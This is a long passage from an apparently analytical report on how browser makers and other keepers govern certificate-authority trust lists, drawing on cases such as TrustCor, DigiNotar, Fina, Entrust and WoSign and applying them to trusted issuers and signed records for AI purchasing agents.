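In November 2022 Joel Reardon, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, wrote to Mozilla's public mailing list about TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama. His message, *concerns about Trustcor* (Reardon, 2022), described links between TrustCor and Measurement Systems, a company whose software kit had put spyware into Android apps. The two companies had registered in Panama a month apart and listed the same officers. Domain records connected both to Vostrom Holdings, which did business as Packet Forensics, a seller of equipment for official wiretaps.

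Serge Egelman, who had worked on the same research, added that a test version of TrustCor's email app, MsgSafe, contained the spyware kit. Every other copy the researchers had found was scrambled to hide how it worked, so TrustCor's developers seemed to have had unusual access to the kit. Reardon also found that MsgSafe sent message text to its own server in readable form, although TrustCor advertised end-to-end encryption.

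Nobody had found a false certificate. Reardon said so several times, and pointed out that he could check only the public logs of website certificates. No comparable logs existed for TrustCor's email and software-signing certificates.

Mozilla replied about two hours later. It gave TrustCor two weeks to answer a list of questions and said what it would do if the answers were good, bad or incomplete. TrustCor's vice president of operations, Rachel McPherson, responded within the hour. She denied that TrustCor shared officers with the other companies, suggested that strangers had set up US firms with similar names, and called the app an abandoned test version. Mozilla decided that TrustCor's answers supported the concerns and that the risk now outweighed the benefit. It stopped accepting TrustCor certificates issued after November 30 and planned to remove the company's roots once the existing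 certificates had expired.

The other three keepers also withdrew trust from TrustCor, though their explanations and timing differed. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2023) gives "loss of confidence" as the reason and announces that Chrome will reject all TrustCor certificates from version 111, due in March 2023. Apple's *Information about distrusting TrustCor Systems Certification Authorities* refers to "issues related to its audits", which were not the focus of the public debate. On November 29, Microsoft's *November 2022 Deployment Notice* (2022) announced restrictions on the three roots. According to TechTarget, McPherson said that Microsoft had taken no part in the discussion and had backdated its cut-off to November 1. If that is right, certificates that customers bought in mid-November, before Microsoft announced the restrictions, stopped working in its software.

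One can object that this was guilt by association. TrustCor lost its business because of who its officers were and what a sister product did. A rule against suspect associations is much vaguer than a rule against issuing false certificates, and a browser maker could stretch it to exclude a competitor it disliked.

I think the removal was still right, and the same reasoning applies to agents. A CA can certify any name, so by the time a false certificate turns up, someone has probably used it. Without public logs, it may never turn up. A keeper that had to wait for proof of a forgery would be useless against a competent, dishonest issuer. The safeguard has to be in the procedure, and Mozilla's was clearly the best of the four because it had specific questions, a deadline, and consequences that everyone knew beforehand.

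### Who keeps the lists

Google runs the Chrome browser, a CA called Google Trust Services and a leading AI laboratory. It writes rules for website CAs while competing with them, and if it kept a list of trusted issuers for agents, it would judge the issuers behind its own agents and those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also has a browser, a CA and an AI business. Mozilla has no CA to protect, but its Firefox browser had a market share of 3%, according to ESD (2023), a group of European certificate providers.

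Browser makers check each other to some extent, because Google's CA needs the approval of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Wilson (2026) announced in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* that Mozilla would stop trusting one Google root for websites and four others for email. These changes were routine and the reasons for them were public, but removing Google's CA altogether would break an enormous number of websites.

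A lapse at Microsoft's CA shows the difficulty. Industry rules required it to revoke a group of faulty certificates within five days, and Microsoft reported that it had not. A commenter asked whether Microsoft was choosing not to revoke them and hoping to stay trusted, when Entrust, a large CA, had lost its trusted status after a process that began with a similar event. The two cases may differ in ways that justify different treatment, but outsiders will especially want to see them compared when the CA belongs to a keeper.

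A CA removed by a browser has little recourse. At Mozilla, it can appeal to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, whose decision is final. That committee is separate from the root program but still part of Mozilla. Google acts "at its sole discretion", and its policy includes no outside appeal. In the EU's system of qualified providers, by contrast, a court can review a supervisor's decision.

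The programs seem to disagree more about timing than about outcomes, although a handful of cases can't establish a rate. All four acted against TrustCor, but on different dates. A commenter in the discussion of *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* asked why Mozilla hadn't adopted Chrome's October 31 cut-off, since a site owner who tested in one browser could wrongly assume the site would work in the other. The programs may disagree more deeply about NetLock. Mozilla's schedule has one of NetLock's roots losing trust for websites in April 2027 because of its age, which suggests that Mozilla hadn't removed the root when Chrome acted in 2025.

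### The fight over Article 45

The EU tried to limit the browsers' discretion by law. Under its eIDAS regulation, qualified providers can issue website certificates that identify the company behind a site, but few websites used them. When the EU revised the regulation, it proposed requiring browsers to recognise these certificates. The dispute that followed was mostly about who should make the final decision on which certificate authorities browsers trust.

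Supporters had a good argument about accountability. Dikshit et al. (2025) note in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* that browser makers and CAs lead the governance of web certificates outside any specific regulatory framework. A browser maker in California could shut out a European provider that had passed its audits and satisfied its national supervisor. Supporters also argued that people should be able to see which business they are dealing with.

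ESD's reply to the critics was weaker. It pointed out that Mozilla was the only browser maker among the ten companies that had signed a protest and that Firefox had few users, but neither fact bears on whether the protest was right.

The critics objected on security grounds. OpenSSF's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023) warns that the proposal could bring in roots that fall short of established security standards and expose people's data. If a browser must accept a CA, it can't demand more of that CA than the law does. A CA that was careless, or under pressure from its government, could then certify a false key for a bank or a newspaper, and whoever held that key could read visitors' traffic.

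The supporters got most of what they wanted in the final text. *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication*, as reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), requires browsers to recognise the certificates and display the company's identity in a user-friendly way, though small browser makers are exempt for their first five years. The certificates are not subject to any mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation.

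Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024) sets out the exception. A browser maker may take precautions only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of particular certificates. It must then notify the Commission, the supervisor, the certificate's holder and the issuer in writing. eMudhra's guessable keys would easily have justified precautions. TrustCor's case probably wouldn't have, because nobody had shown a breach or a bad certificate.

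The EU is carrying out the law in a way that has removed much of the danger. According to inza.blog's *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023), the Commission had 12 months from the law's entry into force, or until May 2025, to choose technical standards. It adopted them in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) applies from January 6, 2027, and its preamble states that browser makers remain free to secure connections and check domains as they think best. The regulation also allows a qualified certificate bound to an ordinary one. The browser can then secure the connection with the ordinary certificate, from a CA on its own list, and use the qualified certificate only to display the company's name.

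In its position paper *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked that qualified providers not need a place on the browsers' lists. It also suggested logging the certificates publicly, but only once Europe has its own logs. Firefox 153 checks and displays qualified certificates by default on desktop computers, though not on Android, according to keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*.

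This division of labour would work for agents. A state-approved provider could vouch for the customer's legal identity, and the cloud provider could use a different list to decide whose keys are safe to accept. Article 45 doesn't require this, because it imposes duties on browser makers and an agent gateway isn't a browser.

### Ways to bind a keeper

Requiring public reasons is the easiest way to restrain browser vendors. Mozilla promises to publicise any removal that it bases on a CA's conduct, and Google requires CAs to report incidents publicly, so anyone can compare cases. This makes it harder for a vendor to treat its own CA more gently than a rival's. A wrongly removed CA can use the published reasons to argue its case, but they give it no remedy. Mozilla can also reject an applicant without explanation, so this restraint is missing at admission, where a new competitor would need it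 most.

Relying on several keepers goes further. Suppose the provider consults $n$ lists and accepts a root that appears on at least $k$ of them. Then it takes

$$k \text{ keepers to admit a bad root, and } n-k+1 \text{ to exclude a good one.}$$

For a website owner who needs every major browser to trust a CA, $k$ equals $n$, so any one keeper can exclude that CA. With two out of three, the provider could tolerate one keeper wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a CA.

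The calculation works only if the keepers make their mistakes independently, but browser makers have a lot in common. They read the same audit reports in the same database, and all of them accepted eMudhra. Their rules have also become more alike. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* dates its 15-year age limit to September 2023, and Chrome adopted the same limit in January 2024. Both removed DigiCert's oldest roots on the same day in April 2026.

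Finance already has a more independent list. X9, a US financial standards group, governs a certificate system unconnected to the browsers. DigiCert, which sells the certificates, recommends them for communication between organisations. The certificates also allow client authentication, which the purchasing agent needs. Someone other than the browsers could therefore run a list for agents in practice, though DigiCert has an obvious interest in promoting X9's system.

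The third restraint is to split the key that signs the list. Sigstore, the software-signing system, divides control of its root among five people from different organisations, and at least three must sign any change. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has a similar arrangement for the DNSSEC key at the root of the DNS. It keeps the key in secure hardware at two US sites, and staff can use it only when at least three of a site's seven outside volunteers take part. A thief who robbed or bribed one holder could not sign a change, and no company could quietly add a root by itself.

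But splitting a key among several holders protects the signature more than the decision behind it. If the holders sign whatever the staff give them, a bad decision will still go through. They need access to the evidence, the right to refuse, and employers who don't all want the same outcome, because holders from three AI companies might agree to keep out a fourth company.

Splitting the key also slows decisions. Chrome's same-day block of eMudhra's keys would have taken longer if Google had first had to reach three people in different time zones. An agent list could let one keyholder suspend a root immediately, for perhaps 14 days, but require several signatures to add a root or remove one permanently. A hasty suspension could still hurt honest customers, but it would lapse unless other keyholders agreed with it.

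### What would settle the dispute for agents

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could collect. They could use the public incident reports to compare how each root program treated the same lapse, such as late revocation, at its own CA, at other large CAs and at small ones. If the sanctions depended on how serious the lapse was, the conflict of interest would look tolerable, and a browser maker with experienced staff might be a sensible keeper for agents too. If they depended on the CA's size or ownership, agents would need a keeper that neither issues certificates nor builds AI systems.

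Once browsers widely recognise qualified certificates, the written notices under Article 45a will show how often browser makers want to act against a state-approved issuer and how supervisors respond. The case against involving governments would be weaker if browser makers and supervisors agreed quickly, and considerably stronger if even one forged certificate stayed in use while officials argued.

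How easily people can leave a list's keeper matters as much as how the keeper behaves. A person who dislikes Chrome's list can switch browsers, but a CA that Chrome rejects can't make visitors to its customers' sites do the same. If cloud providers could switch their agent gateways to another list in an afternoon, without losing honest customers, few gateways would keep using a biased keeper's list for long. But if every gateway came with one company's list built in, that company would need an outside appeal body before it rejected its first issuer.

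## Whether audits and public logs catch failures

A list keeper can act only on failures that someone finds. Two audits missed eMudhra's guessable keys before an outsider recovered them, and critics of audits regard such misses as typical. Failures can also go unnoticed in public logs, where a Croatian CA recorded false certificates for a year and a half before anyone complained.

### What a CA audit covers

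An auditor compares a CA's operations with a written standard. Under WebTrust, the CA's managers state that their controls worked over a period, usually a year. An accounting firm tests that statement and gives an opinion, which may list exceptions. Under the ETSI scheme, an assessment body certifies that the CA meets European standards. Both schemes cover how the CA creates and guards its keys, checks applicants, issues and revokes certificates, and secures its buildings and networks.

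The CA chooses and pays its auditor. *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal*, an essay from the compliance software company Systematic Reasoning, argues that auditors' "incentive is to keep the client". It adds that they examine samples from a scope the CA has selected, and that many are not engineers. The company profits from doubts about ordinary audits, but nobody disputes that CAs pay for them.

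Sleevi (2016), writing from Google in *Misissuance of certificates*, said sources had described "pre-audits" in which a CA or its auditor found faulty certificates. The CA quietly revoked them and updated its documents, and the auditor then gave its approval. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, audits find more problems than their published reports show, and the people relying on the CA never learn of them.

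Sampling limits what a review can find. Industry rules require CAs to check at least 3% of their own certificates, and DigiCert's *Taking a data driven approach towards compliance* describes a team that looks beyond that sample. If a random sample covers a share $s$ of all certificates, the chance that it includes at least one of $n$ false ones is about

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

A 3% random sample has a 3% chance of including a single false certificate, and a 31% chance of including at least one of twelve. The reviewer must then recognise the certificate as false. Sampling works much better for a fault that affects every certificate, such as a badly filled field. It can't catch certificates issued by an intruder if they are missing from the records being sampled.

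### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued website certificates, legally binding electronic signatures and certificates for the Dutch government. It had passed the audits required for these roles. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, describes how an intruder took over all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers.

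The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011. An earlier review by another firm found that one of them had a known software flaw. The certificate servers had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on July 1 by tunnelling through other machines, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar kept its private keys in protected hardware, but the intruder could still use any key that staff had left active.

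DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, it immediately exposed certificates that nobody had ordered. DigiNotar revoked those, found more over the next eight days, and learned on July 28 that someone at an Iranian internet address had looked up the status of one. It believed it had contained the intrusion and did not tell the public.

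It had missed a certificate valid for every Google subdomain. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran, which probably exposed private messages and passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, from the requests that victims' software sent to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was still valid. The number of people affected is uncertain because several can share an address and some older browsers never sent such requests.

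On August 28, a user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked Gmail. Chrome applied an extra check, called pinning, to certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that the standard checks accepted. Few other companies could have protected their users this way, because few make a browser.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar stored its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. The software may also have been able to produce certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could safely rely on any certificate from those servers, so browser makers and the Dutch government withdrew their trust. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

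An audit completed before June 2011 could have found the weaknesses that let the intruder in and hid the traces, though not the fraudulent certificates, which didn't yet exist. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that the company lacked basic security controls, and Fox-IT found many exceptions in its firewall rules. The control that did work was a simple daily comparison, which DigiNotar had previously allowed to break.

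### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

The DigiNotar hack led to Certificate Transparency. Public logs would have let Google see a false certificate in its name within about a day of issue. The Fina case tested whether a well-equipped company would check the logs.

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each one. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days.

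Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its live system. It also said it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, which Cloudflare could not verify. Nine of the revocations came before any public complaint, so Fina's staff had evidently handled these certificates many times without stopping the practice. Fina was on the EU's list of approved providers, which requires regular audits, and on Microsoft's trust list. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla didn't accept it by default.

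All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a log and sells a monitoring service, and still missed them for three reasons:

- Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- Its filters were too weak for the number of certificates it manages, and staff couldn't review them all by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

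Outsiders were the first to notice the certificates. Someone posted about one on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare then received two private reports and misclassified both. Its team responded only after a message to a public mailing list on September 3. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

Cloudflare has found no evidence that anyone used the certificates in an attack, though it acknowledges that it would not be able to see some kinds of interception. It promised better alerts for its own names and addresses, a better process for sorting incoming reports, and a tool for searching logged certificates. It also began working to get DNS software to require proof of logging. Most DNS software doesn't require this proof, so the certificates would still have worked with it if Fina hadn't logged them. Customers have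 to turn on Cloudflare's monitoring themselves, according to its August 2026 documentation, *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*.

### How reliable log monitors are

Most domain owners rely on a monitoring service to watch the logs, because by 2022 the logs were receiving about 15 million new records a day. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested six of these services over 52 days in early 2020. The study's software queried every service about the same domains, merged the results into a reference set, and looked for certificates that only some services had returned. The study found 14 flaws in design or implementation.

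One flaw would have been easy to exploit. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have returned it. The method can't detect a certificate that all six services miss, so there may have been more flaws.

Sun and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which 12.6% to 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing from the results. Those figures are doubtful. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list about them and got a rebuttal from Andrew Ayer, who founded the company behind Cert Spotter, one of the services. Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results, and had counted certificates that browsers would reject anyway and drafts whose final versions Cert Spotter did return.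 He said they could not produce a single valid certificate that was missing. Ayer has a commercial interest in Cert Spotter, but his claims are specific enough for anyone to check.

Monitors can also fall behind the logs they track. In April 2025, *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (Stradling, 2025) reported that the search service crt.sh was about 90 million entries behind on one log, while Cert Spotter had no backlog there. Cloudflare used crt.sh to investigate the Fina certificates five months later. A company that relies on a single monitor can therefore miss a certificate because of a backlog it doesn't know about, so using a second monitor is an inexpensive precaution.

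### Who finds the failures

Systematic Reasoning has counted who found 1,690 CA incidents that Mozilla's public tracker recorded between 2014 and 2025. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* gives these shares:

| Found by | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Browser makers' root programs | 52% |
| Automated tools run by outsiders | 14% |
| The CA itself | 9% |
| Others, without a breakdown | 25% |

The count doesn't list auditors separately, so it doesn't show how much they find. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, an older study by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, examined 379 incidents up to early 2019. CAs had reported 67 of them (18%) themselves. They reported three of the 11 cases in which someone had hacked a CA or one of its partners, and none of the 12 in which someone had issued a rogue certificate. In 25 incidents, the problem was an audit report that was wrong, misleading,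 late or missing.

Both counts probably understate what CAs and auditors catch, because a fault that a CA fixes privately may never reach the tracker. In a case described in NETLOCK (2026), the Hungarian CA's own monitoring detected a problem on June 16, and staff fixed it the next day without treating it as an incident. The problem became public only because someone else opened a ticket on June 29.

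Other recent reports give mixed evidence. SECOM (2026), from a Japanese CA, reports that the CA became aware of a violation when Chrome's root program emailed it. Certainly (2026) reports that a routine monthly review found the CA's broken test pages. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (December 2025), Ayer describes detecting, in one week, 16 CAs that had mishandled a change of logs.

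Most of these incidents are also much less serious than a false certificate. Systematic Reasoning classifies 60% of the 2025 incidents as governance failures, such as missed deadlines and broken policies, up from 21% in 2019. The figures are good evidence that outsiders find many faults that CAs miss or don't disclose, but we can't infer much from them about how often anyone would catch a competent intruder.

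Incidents also get little outside attention. Mozilla took part in 79% of the incident discussions in 2017 but only 8% in 2025, when Chrome took part in 18%. Microsoft, whose list accepted Fina, made no recorded comments on any of the 1,690 incidents.

### Who could recognise a false record of an agent's action

Certificate Transparency works because a domain owner knows which certificates it ordered and can therefore recognise a false one. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) uses automated proofs to test whether, once someone has recognised a false certificate, the system can identify everyone responsible without blaming anyone innocent. It can if the logs are honest, and Chrome's audits of log promises can remove the need for that assumption.

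With an agent's actions, no single party has all of that knowledge. In the cloud renewal, the person who could recognise a false statement depends on what the statement is about:

| False statement | Who could recognise it | What they would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's key belongs to the customer's agent | The customer | A public log, for new certificates in its name |
| The employee approved three years | The employee | A notice of each order placed on their authority, with its length and price |
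| The provider received a three-year order, when the agent asked for one | The customer | The provider's receipts, checked against its own copies of orders |
| The agent placed no other orders in March | Any provider that received one | Its order book, checked against the customer's list |
| The agent ran an approved model | The operator, or the developer if it hosts the model | Records of which model answered each request |

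Only the first row resembles the web. A false certificate names its victim, so anyone who knows that 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare can spot a false certificate for it. But an outsider who reads "three-year renewal" has no reason to suspect that the employee asked for one year. Even the customer's security team would see a valid signature from the right agent for a service the company uses.

Outsiders can count Sello's encrypted receipts, but they can't read the claims in them. The same is true if a company logs only hashes. The people who found Fina's certificates and eMudhra's keys could not have done so from encrypted data. A sensible compromise would be to publish every evidence issuer's certificates, keys and rules in plain text, and encrypt only the records of actions. Outsiders could then still catch a bad issuer, though catching bad records would be left to the companies involved.

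They would have the same problem with false alarms as Cloudflare. Suppose the customer's agents create 10,000 records a day, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. Staff would get about 100 false alarms a day, and one false record a month would be hidden among about 3,000 harmless alerts. The customer could reduce the alerts by flagging only orders above a certain price or length. That would catch the renewal but miss many small thefts.

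A domain owner also gains little by calling a genuine certificate false, but a customer stuck with a three-year contract might save a great deal of money by claiming that the employee asked for one year. The employee might also prefer to blame the agent for a mistake. The provider has the opposite interest, so when either the customer or the provider says that a record is false, the other has reason to doubt it.

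The customer therefore needs to record the request before a dispute begins, in a system that the agent can't change. The employee could enter "one year, at most $50,000" in an approval form, and the approval system could sign those limits with its own key and send them to the provider. The provider's software would compare them with the order and automatically hold a three-year renewal, so nobody would have to spot the mismatch in a log months later. This check would catch an agent that had misread its instructions or followed hidden ones, but it wouldn't help if the employee typed the wrong number or an intruder controlled the approval system.

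### What an audit of an evidence issuer should test

An evidence issuer could be a company that certifies agents or one that runs the recorders that sign their actions. Its auditor should test what the issuer produced as well as its procedures, and the web's failures suggest how:

1. Check every finished public key for known weaknesses.
2. Compare the issuer's published promises with its system settings, and both with the records it has signed. On Mozilla Bugzilla, a questioner asked the Greek CA HARICA in 2026 whether it had automated checks of this kind.
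3. Compare the number of signatures that the protected hardware made with the number of records in the issuer's books. An unexplained signature would be a warning like the one DigiNotar got when its daily check came back.
4. Confirm that activity logs go to a separate machine that the issuing staff can't alter, and that someone gets an alert if a routine check stops running.
5. Plant errors. With the customer's consent, the auditor could request a certificate for an agent it doesn't control, or send an order whose length differs from the approved one, and see who notices.
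6. Report a fault through the issuer's public contact address without warning, and time the response.

Planted errors are especially important for agents because a false record can be well formed. *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)* (2026) found that in several cases a CA's automated checks were running but missed violations that depended on meaning. A format check would likewise accept "three years" as readily as "one year".

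For encrypted records, the auditor would need the customer's permission to open a random sample and compare it with the providers' order books. If 1% of records were false, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only one in a thousand were false, the same chance would require a sample of almost 3,000. Such a sample could expose a recorder that regularly omits the length of contracts, but it would probably miss a single forged renewal, so the customer and provider would still have to check large orders themselves.

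Issuers shouldn't choose their own auditors. The list keeper could collect a fee from every issuer and assign the auditors, who would then risk less by reporting problems. That would give the keeper more power, so it should publish the test results, including those for any issuer it owns.

Planted errors would also provide data that the web has never had, because the auditor knows how many there were. If an issuer caught 60 out of 60, its true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be below 5%, since an issuer that missed 5% would catch all 60 less than one time in 20. For each real failure, the keeper could publish when it began, who found it and when, counting auditors separately. It could then compare audit results with later failures. If issuers with clean audits had as many serious failures in the following year as issuers with poor ones, list keepers should stop relying on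 the audit.

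## How to withdraw a root without discarding honest evidence

When a list keeper learns that an issuer has failed, it can immediately stop accepting the issuer's root, but it must also decide what to do about everything people signed under that root before then. This is rarely a lasting problem for browser makers, because a website whose certificate stops working can get another from a different CA, often within minutes.

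Old evidence is harder to replace. In the cloud renewal, a customer that regrets the contract won't sign the order again under a better root. If the provider's software simply deletes the old root, it will reject genuine orders along with forged ones.

Old records can fail verification even when nobody has done anything wrong. Golaszewski and colleagues checked an image that Arizona's Secretary of State had signed with Content Credentials in a pilot program. The image passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

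### How browsers have withdrawn roots

Browser makers have become much better at withdrawing a root without rejecting honest certificates. The table gives Chrome's terms for four withdrawals, but the notice for WoSign and StartCom is Mozilla's.

| CA | Grounds | Notice before the cut-off | Date that decided | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Backdated certificates and a concealed takeover | None; Mozilla announced an October 21 cut-off on October 24 | Issue date, plus public logging or a known customer | Some accepted for a time, then none |
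| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Faulty certificates and poor supervision of outside issuers | About 4 months for new certificates, 15 for full removal | Issue date | Rejected in two stages |
| Entrust, 2024 | Six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments | 137 days | Log timestamp | Accepted until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock, 2025 | A similar pattern of failures | 62 days | Earliest log timestamp | Accepted until they expire |

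Symantec was one of the largest CAs, so its removal took the longest. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google first proposed August 2017 as the date to begin rejecting the oldest certificates, and Mozilla suggested late 2017. Google's final plan moved it to April 2018.

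Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the three stages:

1. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after December 1, 2017.
2. Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 1, 2016, which Google considered the most at risk.
3. Chrome 70 rejected all the rest, starting in October 2018 with a small share of users and reaching everyone over several weeks.

Google had required Symantec to log its new certificates publicly from June 1, 2016, so outsiders were less likely to find faults in the older ones. The stages gave websites time to move, but a site that replaced a 2015 certificate with another from Symantec's old systems had to replace that one too before Chrome 70.

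For Entrust, Google switched to a gentler method. Chrome checks the timestamp that a public log gave each certificate, rejects certificates logged after the cut-off, and accepts earlier ones. Google moved the cut-off from October 31, 2024 to November 11 to match a Chrome release. A website could renew with Entrust the day before the cut-off and keep using the certificate until it expired. Website certificates lasted up to 398 days at the time, so the last ones would have expired in December 2025. According to DigiCert, a competitor that wanted Entrust's customers, Apple's cut-off was November 15 and Mozilla's was November 30.

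Google gave Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock less than half as much notice. Short notice is easier to defend when existing certificates keep working, because a website only has to find a new CA by its next renewal. Google used the same kind of cut-off for eMudhra's remaining root in November 2026.

A CA that is about to lose its business may stop following the rules. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) therefore warned the departing CAs to keep complying, or face faster removal or limits on the names they could certify. An agent list would need a stronger arrangement, because people might query a failed issuer's revocation records for a decade. Someone else should hold a copy of those records in case the issuer goes bankrupt, as DigiNotar did.

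Symantec's schedule is a poor model for evidence because it ended with the rejection of every certificate, including those issued honestly. The Entrust method is much closer to what a provider needs. But while Chrome can eventually delete Entrust's roots, a provider would have to keep the roots it withdraws and record the date after which they no longer count.

### Why WoSign's dates could not decide

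Using the date that the signer wrote in the record would be simpler, but it is unreliable because the signer can backdate the record, as the WoSign case shows. From January 1, 2016, industry rules banned new website certificates that used SHA-1, an old hash function that had become too weak. Browser makers planned to enforce the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept issuing them but dated them December 2015.

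Mozilla counted 64 such certificates in its incident ticket. In another message, it described an issuing system that produced a SHA-1 certificate dated December 20, 2015 when a requester set one option to "1". Every signature on these certificates was valid. Mozilla's list of problematic practices tolerated slight backdating for technical reasons, but not to avoid a deadline.

WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling the browser makers. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), representatives of both companies denied the backdating and the purchase until the evidence was conclusive.

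Mozilla then set Firefox to reject any certificate with a start date after October 21, 2016, even though WoSign had falsified this same kind of date. To back up the cut-off, Mozilla threatened to remove the roots immediately and permanently if it found more backdating. The threat made some sense against a company that hoped to be readmitted, but it would not deter a thief with a stolen key.

In *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, Whalley (2016) announced that Google Chrome would accept a certificate issued before the cutoff date only if it also met Chrome's public logging policy or belonged to a domain on a list of known customers. Some honest customers lost their certificates as a result. Ivan Ristic's blog (2017) explains that without widespread logging, nobody could verify a certificate's dates, so browser makers had no reliable way to keep all the existing certificates working.

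### Time from someone other than the signer

*PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) proposes a solution for CAs that have become too big to revoke. In March 2013, a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid website certificates, so revoking it would have cut off about a quarter of secure websites. Under PKISN, every certificate must appear in a public log. If a CA's key leaks, the CA can revoke it from a chosen point in the log's timeline, and certificates logged before that point stay valid. The CA signs this revocation with a separate key that it keeps offline, so someone who steals the everyday key can't use it to revoke honest certificates.

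Which logged time the provider should check depends on whose key was stolen. If a thief steals a CA's key, the customers' own keys are still safe, so the provider should compare the certificate's logged time with the time of the theft. For example, if the purchasing agent's certificate was in the log by February and the CA's key was stolen in March, an order the agent signs in April is still sound. If the thief steals the agent's own key, the genuine certificate can't show who signed the order, so the provider needs the logged time of the order itself.

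C2PA uses outside time-stamping services to record when a file was signed. When a camera or editing program signs a file, it can send the service a hash. The service adds the current time, signs the result with its own key and returns it. As the Content Authenticity Initiative explains, software can then confirm that the certificate was valid when the file was signed, even if it has since expired or been revoked.

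Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, published in January 2026, lets a trust list give each root a start date and an end date. The software that checks a file compares both dates with the file's time-stamp, so a list keeper can retire a root without invalidating older files. If a file has no time-stamp, the software uses the current date instead, and the file fails once the root's end date has passed.

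The rules for a revoked signing certificate are harder to satisfy. The signing program can request the certificate's status from the CA and store the signed reply in the file. If the reply lists the certificate as good and the file has a valid time-stamp, the file can still pass validation after the certificate is revoked. Without a stored reply, the checking software may query the CA online. The file then passes only if the certificate was revoked after the time-stamp and the time-stamp falls within the period that the CA's reply covers.

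A status reply fetched in 2028 normally covers only a few days in 2028, so a photograph from 2026 would fail that last condition even if the revocation came in 2027. Taken literally, C2PA's online check would reject the honest files that time-stamps are meant to protect. An agent's recorder should therefore store both a time-stamp and a status reply whenever it signs.

Time-stamps can also be replaced. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in C2PA's signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can remove it and attach another without detection. An honest service attests only the current time, so a replacement can make an old file look new but can't make a new file look old. It could still void an honest record if someone replaced a February time-stamp with one from after the revocation. The provider can protect itself by keeping its own copy of each order.

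The second weakness is that a thief could steal the time-stamping key. *SealClub* (2022), a design for authenticating paper documents, acknowledges that time-stamps can't protect earlier documents if a thief has both that key and the issuer's. C2PA doesn't require software to check whether anyone has revoked a time-stamping service's certificate. A public log with witnesses is harder to defeat, because the thief would also have to corrupt enough of the witnesses.

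Sello, the protocol in which the called service signs a receipt, uses the log's clock. Its registry file lists each revoked key with a revocation date $R$. If $t_L$ is the time at which the log added a receipt, the customer accepts a receipt signed with that key only if

$$t_L < R$$

Szalachowski and colleagues had the idea for this rule in 2016, and Chrome applied a very similar test to Entrust in 2024, so Figuera gives Sello too much credit by presenting the rule as novel and missing from current log systems. The precedents are good news for a provider choosing a rule, because Chrome's version has already worked on a large scale.

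### A stolen key and five records

Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's key on March 1. The customer discovers the theft and revokes the key on June 1. The provider holds five records signed with the key, and it can apply any of four rules:

- Total removal: reject everything signed with the key.
- Signer's date: accept a record if the date written in it is before June 1.
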